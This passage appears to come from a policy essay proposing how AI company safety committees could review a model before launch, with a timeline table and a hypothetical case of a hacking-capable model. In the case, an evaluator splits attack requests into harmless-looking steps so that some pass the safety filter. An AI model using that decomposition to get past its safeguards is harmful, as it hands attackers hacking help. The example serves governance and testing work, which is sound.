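The procedure below combines internal audit, the committee's own technical adviser, an evaluator who reports to the committee, a written argument and a recorded vote. No study has tested this combination. The procedure doesn't add a new ethics board because existing committees could do that work.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably adopt most of it now, since the committee can halt a release and the company's foundation has a right to use its models and staff. Anthropic's board would first have to give its safety and risk committee authority to hold back a model.

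| When | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks before launch | Testers | Write a plan with the tools, the number of attempts and the score that counts as crossing the threshold |
| The same week | Internal auditor and the committee's adviser | Ask for changes, then file the final plan so that nobody can alter it unnoticed |
| Five to three weeks before | Testers and the outside evaluator | Testers run the plan, and the evaluator repeats part of it and attacks the safeguards |
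| Two weeks before | Staff, chief executive and evaluator | Staff write the safety case, the chief executive signs it, and the evaluator writes the case against release |
| One week before | Committee | Questions the testers and the evaluator, partly without executives in the room, then votes |
| Launch day or the day of a refusal | Committee | Publishes the vote and any conditions, with its reasons to follow within a month |

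Suppose the testers' draft plan for the hacking model allows one attempt at each network. The adviser points out that a criminal could keep trying, so the testers raise the limit to ten. The model breaks into 18 networks on the first attempt and 26 within ten attempts, which is above the threshold of 20. The evaluator repeats the test on ten of the networks and gets similar results.

Staff argue in the safety case that the filter for attack requests makes the model safe enough to sell. The evaluator split 200 such requests into harmless-looking steps, and 30 got through the filter. At the meeting, a director asks the engineer who built the filter whether she expected this. She says she did, and that she needs another month to fix it.

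The committee votes 4 to 1 to delay the launch until the same evaluator repeats the attack and no more than four requests get through. The dissenting member writes that hospitals and banks need the model now to find their own weaknesses. The secretary records her reason along with the votes, the condition and a date for the second test.
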